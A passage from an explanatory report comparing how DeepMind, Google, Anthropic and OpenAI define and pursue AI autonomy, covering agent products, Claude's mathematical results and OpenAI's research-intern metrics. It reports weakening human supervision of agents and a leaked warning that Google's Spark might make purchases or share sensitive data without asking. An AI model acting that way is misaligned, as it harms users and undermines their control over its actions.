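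The same ratings show that a system can be more autonomous than another but much less general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car A.4 for autonomy, above the A.3 they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, when it has software to operate. The car can only drive, while the model can work in many fields. AlphaGo, which only plays Go, also gets A.3. Their scale, like DeepMind's, ends at full autonomy, but they say full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

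*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rated DeepMind's treatment of generality more favorably. It assessed whether independent evaluators could use each definition to settle whether a system is AGI. DeepMind's levels scored "high" on generality and on being explicit about autonomy, but "partial" on whether anyone could turn them into a test, how precisely they specify the human comparison, and how stable they would be over time. OpenAI's charter definition scored "partial" on all five criteria. It mentions autonomy but gives no condition that an evaluator could check.

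The audit scores autonomy on clarity, so a definition that required full autonomy could also have earned a high score. The high score for generality looks generous, because the audit lets a definition earn it by fixing a set of domains in advance, and DeepMind's researchers left the choice of tasks open. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that the method still needs testing by independent scorers. Aguilera Briones also examines who controls each definition, and notes that a leading AI lab wrote these levels, has an interest in how they rank the systems it evaluates, and provides for no outside verification. This is a good reason to want a public test, though it doesn't show that the ratings are biased.

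### Autonomy in DeepMind's newer frameworks

Google DeepMind began to fill the gap in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), whose co-authors include three of the people who devised the original levels. The paper divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test an AI on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and plot where the AI falls in the human range. This would produce a profile of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

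Autonomy is not one of the ten, though it was part of an early description of artificial general intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of both frameworks, coined the term in 2001 for a book that described such systems as having a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control". Burnell and colleagues also leave a system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks, for separate tests.

The framework does include many of the skills an agent needs. Executive functions include planning and setting goals, and generation includes operating a computer and using tools. A system that could only reply in text would therefore have gaps in its profile, even if its replies were excellent. But a system gets no credit for working unsupervised or for a long time. Burnell and colleagues also recommend measuring speed, since a system that needs six hours to fix a bug will usually be far less useful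 than one that needs a minute.

The human baseline has also changed, from adults skilled at the task in the 2023 levels to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The new median is much easier to beat on specialist work, since most adults in that sample can't write software or read a medical scan. The two frameworks' "median" scores are therefore not interchangeable.

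In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest with $200,000 in prizes to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Some of these bear directly on autonomy. Morris and colleagues had suggested that their top three autonomy levels might work well only if an AI had good metacognitive and social skills, such as knowing when to ask for help. Coding agents were already in regular use by March 2026, but good tests were still scarce for some of the abilities that would justify trusting them.

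Genewein and colleagues also leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI. They define it as a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, citing the Competent level from 2023. Their definition of superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts working together on a problem for ten years. Like OpenAI Level 5, this compares AI with a large organisation, but it measures the quality of the results and doesn't require the AI to run anything. They considered a definition much closer to full autonomy, under which an AI would be superintelligent once adding a large group of people made virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because the system would still need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

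## What does Google mean by the "agentic era"?

Google's executives talk about eras of AI and have no numbered levels like OpenAI's. They have called the current era the "agentic era" since December 2024, when Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, announced it. They mean that Google's AI now takes actions for people as well as answering their questions, but they haven't defined a threshold for the era. Seventeen months after the announcement, in *I/O 2026*, the published version of a speech at Google's annual developer conference, Pichai (2026) described the company both as entering the agentic era and as firmly in it.

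### Agents "with your supervision"

Google introduced the phrase with Gemini 2.0, a model it released on 11 December 2024. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai defined agentic models as ones that understand more about the world around the user, think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision". He wrote that Gemini 1.0 was about organising and understanding information. Gemini 2.0 could also run code and use other software, such as Google Search.

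Pichai's definition limits autonomy by excluding systems that work with no supervision. OpenAI instead emphasizes independence, defining agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks".

Google showed three main prototypes with the model. One of them, Project Astra, was an assistant that people could talk to through an Android phone. It could look things up in Search and Maps and remember up to ten minutes of a session. Google called it an agent, but it mostly answered questions. According to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, the company later moved Astra's screen sharing and video understanding into Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app. Android Central's *What is Project Astra?* describes Gemini Live as available on millions of phones, so Astra reached the public largely as a tool-like feature.

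Project Mariner could operate a web browser by reading the screen, typing, scrolling and clicking. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, but Google admitted that it was slow and sometimes inaccurate. It could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as purchases. Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026 and directed its users to Gemini Agent, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that many of Mariner's features went into the Gemini API, the service through which outside developers use Google's models.

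The third prototype, Jules, was a coding agent that worked inside GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could take a reported problem, plan a fix and carry it out, "all under a developer's direction and supervision". Google soon described it more boldly as "not a co-pilot, not a code-completion sidekick, but an autonomous agent", according to The Letter Two's *Google's Jules Coding Agent Exits Beta, Joins the AI Coding Arms Race* (2025). By then, test users had publicly shared more than 140,000 code improvements made with Jules, according to Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*. In October 2026 Google announced that it would gradually shut Jules down and apply what it had learned to Antigravity, its newer platform for programming with agents (Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026)).

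Neither closure was a retreat from agents. In both cases Google ended an experiment and put the technology into products it was promoting harder.

### Does AGI have to act?

Pichai presented agents mainly as useful products. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a more ambitious reason for building them in Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI*. He argued that a system on the path to AGI must "obviously" be able to "reason, break down problems and carry out actions in the world". Axios reported that he saw semi-autonomous agents as an important intermediate step. But he expected that AGI would still need two or three breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

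Hassabis's argument is hard to dispute as a claim about capability. Most people can book a train or run an experiment, and a system that could only describe how to do these things would lack an ability most people have. But a lab could confirm in a closed test environment that its model can act, then release it as a program that only answers questions. The argument therefore supports building systems that can act, but it is much less relevant to how autonomous they should be.

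Hassabis also appealed to history, telling Axios that DeepMind had worked on agents "from the beginning", with systems that could plan, act and achieve objectives in games such as chess and Go. That is a decent argument that agents are good for research, because a system that acts can learn from the results. It's a weaker argument for agents as products, since a Go program can't do anything outside the game. When he gave the interview, Hassabis had just accepted a Nobel Prize for work on the protein program AlphaFold, DeepMind's most celebrated contribution to science, which is a tool rather than an agent.

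Google may also have had a commercial reason. Hassabis acknowledged "diminishing returns" across the industry from making language models bigger. If each new model would be a smaller improvement than the last, letting models act was another way to make them more useful.

### A universal assistant with a world model

In May 2025, Hassabis's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* set out what Google's agents were supposed to lead to, an AI that understands the user's situation and can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". The "ultimate vision" was for the Gemini app to become this assistant, which would handle everyday tasks and dull paperwork and make unprompted recommendations.

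To get there, Google planned to turn Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, into a world model, which can simulate parts of the world and use the simulation to plan. Before acting, an agent with a good world model can predict what each possible action would lead to, compare the outcomes and pick the best. AlphaGo could look ahead like this because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does to the board. Trip planning has no such rules, so an assistant has to have learned that, for example, a traveller with two children and a 30-minute connection will probably miss the second train.

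Google's evidence for the plan was mostly about the physical world. Hassabis pointed to Genie 2, which generates 3D environments that a person can explore, to how well Google's video generator, Veo, models physics, and to robots that adjust their movements as they go. These have little in common with tasks like doing paperwork or predicting whether a hotel will agree to a refund. The plan was a reasonable research bet, but Google hadn't yet shown that simulating objects would help with such tasks.

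A world model isn't autonomous in itself either. A person can use a simulator to explore possibilities and then make the decision themselves. Google had called its world model research a critical step towards its universal assistant. One result was Gemini Omni, a better tool for making and editing videos on request, which Pichai announced when he discussed world models a year later.

In the 2025 post, Hassabis announced that Mariner could now work on up to ten tasks at a time, including bookings and purchases. He called safety central to the work and cited a large Google study on the ethics of AI assistants, but he didn't mention supervision.

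### The "agentic Gemini era"

At I/O on 19 May 2026, Pichai welcomed his audience to "the agentic Gemini era". The main consumer product was Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs on Google's own computers, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) presents Spark as a change from an assistant that answers questions to "an active partner that does real work on your behalf and under your direction". A user could have Spark read each month's credit card statement and flag hidden subscription fees, or turn scattered meeting notes into a document and draft an email to go with it.

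Google launched Antigravity 2.0, an application for programmers to manage groups of "autonomous AI agents". Spark runs on the same underlying software, which Google first built for writing code and was now adapting for consumers. Search gained agents that look for information in the background.

Google used the word "agent" loosely. One of its new agents, Daily Brief, reads the user's email and calendar and writes a morning summary with suggested next steps. It works unattended but leaves the user to act on what it finds. Pichai also promised an "agentic" Search that could write code to build an interactive graphic for a single question. The coding happens in the background, and the user still types a question and gets an answer.

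Many of the launches weren't agents under any definition. Besides Omni, Google announced an image editor called Google Pics, a way to turn rambling speech into a document, and Ask YouTube, which answers a question by finding the relevant moment in a video. The tool-like products also had far more users. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, while Google offered Spark first to testers, then to American subscribers on its Ultra plan.

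In the speech, Pichai called stories of how people use AI "the best measure of progress". As a proxy, he offered the number of tokens, or small chunks of data, that Google's models process. He didn't measure progress by autonomy or mention AGI.

| Month | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | About 480 trillion |
| May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion |

This measure probably favors agents over tools, although it looks neutral. An agent that spends an hour reading files and correcting its own mistakes will usually use many more tokens than a chatbot giving one answer, even if the chatbot's answer was more useful to the user.

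### Do the launches conflict with DeepMind's levels?

Morris and colleagues argued that greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but not necessarily the right choice. Google's launches are consistent with this, because a company that decides case by case can still choose agents often. Google also seems to have chosen different levels of autonomy within a single product. Spark can flag a suspicious fee without being asked each time, but Google designed it to check with the user before it spends money or sends an email. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is an observer for the first task and an approver for the other two.

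Google's story about these products is harder to reconcile with the framework. If agents define an era, products that leave the work to the user sound outdated. A story about successive eras also has no obvious place for activities, such as exams, that Morris and colleagues would keep free of AI. Google's "ultimate vision" is uncomfortably close to the only example they gave of full autonomy, a personal assistant, though Google has not promised that its assistant will be fully autonomous.

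Google's repeated references to supervision are worth taking seriously because they correspond to features that users can see, such as Spark's requests for approval. But users now supervise agents less closely. In 2024 Mariner worked in the tab its user had open, where they could watch every click. Nobody can closely watch ten tasks at once, or an agent running in a data centre while their laptop is shut. Users can still give instructions, approve certain steps and check the results. Pichai's wording also changed from "with your supervision" to "under your direction", which doesn't require a person to watch the agent.

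The approval step may not be completely reliable either. Before the launch, Android Authority reported on a leaked set-up screen warning that Spark could sometimes share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves, and this one includes no estimate of how often either would happen.

Google's plans for Spark are the best evidence of a conflict. Google expected Spark to gain autonomy gradually, according to projuktizonebd's *Googles Gemini Spark announced* (2026). At first users would approve every purchase, while a payments system set firm limits on how much Spark could spend, where and on what. Josh Woodward, who runs Google Labs, compared this to "giving a teenager their first debit card". Parents expect to relax the rules as a teenager grows up, so the comparison suggests that close supervision is temporary.

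DeepMind's researchers wouldn't necessarily object to Google loosening Spark's limits as it became more reliable, because their levels tie autonomy to capability. The conflict would be clear if Google removed approvals that users still wanted, or treated every remaining approval as a defect to fix. Spark's early record doesn't show either. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists updates up to mid-July, which mostly gave Spark more things to do, such as editing shared documents and connecting to Instacart, a grocery delivery service. None removed an approval step, and one made Spark's requests for the user's input more detailed.

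Google's later launches in 2026 were less consistent about agents. In September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the company's new flagship model as the start of an "era of frontier intelligence", which is a claim about capability. In November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called a cheaper model Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows". That month, the menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page summed up the main Gemini models as "Build intelligent agents" and listed separate models for making images, video and music. The menu associates general-purpose AI with agents and more specialised models with tools, whereas DeepMind's levels separate generality from autonomy. However, a menu is limited evidence, and Gemini also powers many tool-like products, including AI Overviews.

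## What did Anthropic's roadmap promise?

In Anthropic's roadmap, its AI model, Claude, assists people in 2024, collaborates with them in 2025 and pioneers in 2027. The roadmap appeared in February 2025 as a picture near the end of *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, a post announcing a new model and the company's first coding agent. Anthropic's promises are easier to check than Google's or OpenAI's, because Google has no threshold for its agentic era and OpenAI put no dates on its five levels.

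### From hours to years

Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet* quotes much of the picture's wording. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code* adds that Claude was supposed to match human experts at the second step.

| Year | Step | What Claude does | Human effort replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Assists | Helps people do their current work better | Not specified |
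| 2025 | Collaborates | "hours of independent work for you" | Hours of an expert's work |
| 2027 | Pioneers | Finds "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems" | Years of a team's work |

In the roadmap, Claude goes from helping with a person's work in 2024 to doing some of it alone in 2025. The 2027 step requires only that Claude's solutions "would have taken teams years to achieve", not that Claude work independently, so a tool-like system that produced such a solution in reply to one question would qualify.

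A team of five working for three years puts in about 30,000 hours, 6,000 times the work in a five-hour task. If Claude had to reach that level by handling steadily longer tasks, their length would need to double about every two months for two years.

Claude Code was a much more modest product that, in early tests, completed tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic called it "an active collaborator" that kept the user "in the loop at every step". The company also said the two launches brought it closer to AI that enriches what people can achieve, partly because the products could "work autonomously".

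A system could meet the 2027 step by making breakthroughs in one field while being mediocre in the rest. Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, therefore read too much into the step when he took it to be basically an assumption that AGI would arrive that year. Anthropic did expect something like AGI on a similar schedule, but it described that system elsewhere and in much more demanding terms.

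### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he instead uses "powerful AI", which he defines by six properties and sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Skill |
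| Can do anything a person working remotely can do through a computer, and do it better than the best people | Range of actions, and skill |
| Completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks autonomously, asking for clarification when necessary | Autonomy |
| Has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment | Range of actions |
| Runs as millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Scale and speed |
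| The copies can work separately or together | Coordination |

Only the third property is plainly about autonomy. The copies in the last row are independent of each other, but not necessarily of people. The third property alone excludes tool-like systems, since Amodei specifies that powerful AI "does not just passively answer questions". He compares it to a smart employee, and employees have managers, so the definition doesn't require full autonomy. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the person in charge could still have the role of consultant.

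Amodei argues most clearly for agents over tools when he discusses biology. He thinks people underestimate AI because they imagine software for analysing data, when they should imagine a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them using laboratory robots or by directing people. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that with more talented researchers such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often.

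But not all of his evidence favours agents. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They lacked an idea, which a system that only answered questions might have supplied. The case for a virtual biologist is stronger in the long series of experiments that turns such an idea into a working technique.

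### What would slow the geniuses down?

Amodei rejects the view that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, more intelligence is of little use when something else is holding up the work, and he lists five things that could:

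- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and habits change slowly.
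- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on live animals. He also rejects the view that these limits would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add.

### How the prediction changed

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. On 6 March 2025, shortly after publishing the timeline, Anthropic (2025) used the "country of geniuses" phrase in a submission to the US government and said that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The submission listed four properties of powerful AI but left out the millions of copies and their ability to work together.

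On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission more confidently. Citing Amodei's essay, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, although the essay had presented this timing as an early possibility. It also cited the "increased autonomy" of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code as evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon, plainly counting autonomy as progress. Anthropic used the forecast to support large requests, including a national target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

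In January 2026, Amodei used the phrase as a warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeats the six properties and asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a competent security official might call this the most serious national security threat in a century. Fortune (2026) opened its coverage with that line. Amodei gave a looser date than Anthropic's website did, writing that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or "considerably further out".

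The same essay effectively adds a step to the roadmap, one that, unlike the "pioneers" step, requires autonomy. Amodei wrote that Anthropic might be only one or two years from the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei didn't present this step simply as a goal, and later in 2026 he called for companies to pace AI development.

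### Did Claude do "hours of independent work"?

Claude could do hours of work by the end of 2025, if the hours are those a person would have needed. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, compared with the roughly 45 minutes Anthropic reported for Claude Code in February. But the agent would fail about half the time on tasks of that length, a failure rate most clients would not accept from a human expert.

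The promise looks worse when measured by running time, since hardly any Claude Code turns lasted even 45 minutes in January 2026. Most users gave the agent short tasks and then checked the results. That changed somewhat over the following months. In a study of Claude Code sessions over seven months, Anthropic found that people increasingly used the agent for whole jobs, such as deploying software or analysing data, and that the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%.

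The clearest case of long independent work came in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. As Anthropic describes it, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis in those sessions, but it found a new lower bound related to it. Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude, but the work would have failed without his second prompt.

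### Has Claude become a pioneer?

Two results from late 2026 are the best candidates. The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is central to computer science. The input is a formula made of many small conditions, each involving at most three variables, and the question is whether some way of setting every variable to true or false satisfies all the conditions at once. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could escape this kind of growth, meaning that for some fixed δ greater than zero, the hardest formulas would always take at least about

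2^(δn)

steps. Many computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Claude refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Such an algorithm can still be hopelessly slow in practice. A running time of 2^(n/log n) would be enough to refute the hypothesis, for instance.

People contributed very little to the proof. According to Anthropic, an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. AI models then wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and other copies of the same models reviewed it, according to the paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*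 (2026). The website that hosts the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts", so people didn't yet fully understand the proof when Anthropic posted it. Anthropic's short account of the discovery doesn't make clear who chose the problem. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

The second result, from 2 December, settled the invariant subspace problem. When a ball rotates about an axis, every point on the axis stays in place. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace because the rotation maps it into itself. A Hilbert space extends the lengths and angles of ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions. The problem was to determine whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.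 Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

Specialists had worked on this for decades. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but needn't have angles. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville separately posted papers arguing that no counterexample existed in Hilbert space. Claude's proof contradicts that conclusion. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), contrasts the length of Claude's paper with the age of the subject.

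People again contributed mostly at the end. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic credited an internal Claude model with the work, while its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof themselves, and three separate checking programs accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote an explanation of the construction for human readers.

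Both results came before 2027 and fit the wording of "pioneers", because they are breakthroughs on hard problems and Claude found the central ideas. Nobody can verify the remaining condition, that a team would have needed years. The invariant subspace problem comes closest to meeting it, because experts had tried for decades to solve it and failed. Few people can have spent years trying to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since most of the field was building on it.

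von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, explains why such estimates are difficult. New ideas drive progress in mathematics, he writes, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. A former physicist, he therefore challenged AI companies to do a calculation in particle theory that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach because of its size. Claude did it within a month. The amount of human work saved is easier to estimate there, but it's less obviously a breakthrough, and a person had chosen the problem.

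People's share of the work seems to have shrunk over 2026. In July, Willison (2026) highlighted the prompts Anthropic's researchers had used to get Claude to find weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the AES encryption standard. One researcher complained that the models assumed the task was impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". Sumner needed far less prompting in August, and Anthropic reported no human input at all for the 3-SAT algorithm in October. The problems and models differed, though, and Anthropic chose which successes to publish. Collaboration also continued, and in November Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a result to a mathematician at the company who had Claude's help.

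Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a much higher standard, and Claude's work in mathematics doesn't show that Anthropic has reached it. The definition covers most fields, including work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations, which AI did badly in METR's November tests. The limits Amodei describes also matter least in mathematics, whereas a virtual biologist would have to wait for cells to grow and regulators to approve trials.

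## Has OpenAI built an automated research intern?

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, a more modest target than a country of geniuses. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had one. The claim is probably true by the definition in that announcement, but the published evidence does not show that the system meets the more demanding description OpenAI gave six months earlier.

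### Did the target move?

Altman announced the intern in October 2025, along with a larger goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail", and the company's leaders said on a livestream that month that the dates could be completely wrong. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in MIT Technology Review that the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star", and described both systems in more detail.

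| Date of statement | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An automated intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | A "true" automated AI researcher |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days | A full research system made up of many agents |
| September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | An automated researcher that can work under human supervision |

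Neither date slipped, and the task length stayed at a few days between March and September. But the description of the intern changed from "autonomous" to "under human direction", which allows more human involvement.

OpenAI's target moved towards what its agents could already do. An intern could be both autonomous and under "direction" if a manager chose the task and then left them alone with it. But OpenAI's own data show people stepping in during the work as well, so "direction" in September covered more than setting the task. However, the word "intern" always implied a supervisor, and "autonomous" was arguably the word that didn't fit.

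The 2028 goal softened similarly. Heaven reported that in March OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that could work coherently for as long as necessary. The September announcement puts more emphasis on human supervision.

The September definition of the intern is also loose. The system must be able to carry out such tasks, but the definition sets no minimum success rate. Some of the tasks must take a few days, but one or two of that length might be enough. OpenAI also published this definition in the same post in which it declared success, so outsiders couldn't hold the company to it beforehand.

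### What does an agent-workday count?

The most widely reported number in the September post is 3.1. By mid-August, OpenAI wrote, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so the ratio is

total agent running time in hours / (8 × human workdays)

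An agent that runs nonstop adds three agent-workdays every 24 hours. A ratio of 3.1 is therefore roughly equivalent to each researcher having one agent running around the clock, or six agents running for about four hours each.

This figure measures activity. An agent that spends the night on a hopeless approach adds just as much to the total as one that fixes a bug holding up a whole team. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. It is easy to misread as a measure of output. In Fortune, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for each day that people worked.

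OpenAI also reported, in dollars, how much its researchers use agents. It updated the figures on 18 November in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures from the second report are taken from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Use of agents | September report | November report |
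|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices for outside customers, not the company's actual costs. They also rose much faster than running time. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said researchers may have been doing more, switching to more expensive models, or using models and software that had changed how they work. A researcher who switched to a model at twice the price would look twice as dependent on agents, even with the same number of requests.

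Some of the less prominent evidence is better. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and as far as OpenAI could tell, the questions hadn't moved to another channel run by people. This suggests that agents took over work that somebody needed done. That work is also fairly tool-like, since a researcher who asks why a job crashed may only want an answer.

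The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had acquired much more computing power over that period, which would have let people run more experiments even without agents.

### How often do the agents succeed?

Success rates are a closer measure of what the word "intern" means. To estimate them for the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent read records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The AI agent estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI then excluded the tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

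From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Task length is again the time a person would need. Kahn mistook this for the time the agents spent, the same mistake people make about METR's time horizons.

The November report, which used an updated method, gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention.

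| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models and delivering their answers to users).

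These headline figures stop at eight hours, while the definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days. The success rate on longer tasks can be roughly estimated by assuming that a typical task would take a person three hours in the shorter range and six in the longer range. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through OpenAI's two October figures, then gives a success rate of 50% on tasks of about 2 hours 20 minutes and about 18% on tasks of three full working days. Two averages are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, but the result suggests that the agents would probably finish some multi-day tasks unaided and fail at most of them.

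The same curve reaches 80% only for tasks of about 17 minutes. Naam (2026) makes a more detailed comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and gets a similar answer. He estimates that extrapolating from METR's benchmark would have the best models succeeding 80% of the time at 26.7-hour tasks by September 2026. The task length he derives from OpenAI's internal data is 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes, and the one he derives from Google's internal data is about nine minutes.

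Naam concludes that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He is right that tidy tasks with automatic scoring make agents look more capable than they are. But part of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from what OpenAI counts. A researcher might interrupt an agent after changing their mind, or ask for something nobody could do, and neither would show that the agent lacked skill. People also don't complete 80% of their four-hour tasks without talking to a colleague, and OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for human interns.

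### Could changes in delegation explain the rise?

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change over time. The success rate can therefore rise because the agents improve or because people learn what the agents are good at. OpenAI acknowledged this in November.

The effect could be large. If agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, and always succeeded at the rates OpenAI reported (79% and 25%), their overall success rate would be about 36% when monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks. Raising monitoring's share to three fifths would raise the rate to about 57%. That increase of more than 20 percentage points, without any improvement in the agents, is nearly as large as the real increase for two-to-four-hour tasks.

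Some evidence suggests that delegation shifted in this direction. The September report sorts researchers' use of agents into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, using a classification from the research group Epoch AI. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, but OpenAI singled out the increases in technical help and in the monitoring of runs. Agents later did very well at monitoring.

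The bias could also run the other way. As people come to trust agents, they tend to give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These users were mostly outside customers, but OpenAI's own researchers have very likely become more ambitious too. Comparing tasks of the same length removes only part of this bias, because some three-hour tasks are much harder than others.

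Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably made the September rates look better. It is much harder to tell whether an agent chose a sensible experiment than whether a program runs. If agents are worse at tasks that require this kind of judgment, as most outside tests suggest, the tasks OpenAI excluded would tend to be ones the agents did badly.

So the direction of the overall bias is unclear. A doubling in seven months is large enough that better agents very likely explain some of it, especially since OpenAI released stronger models during that time. OpenAI could measure how much by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

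### Tests outside OpenAI
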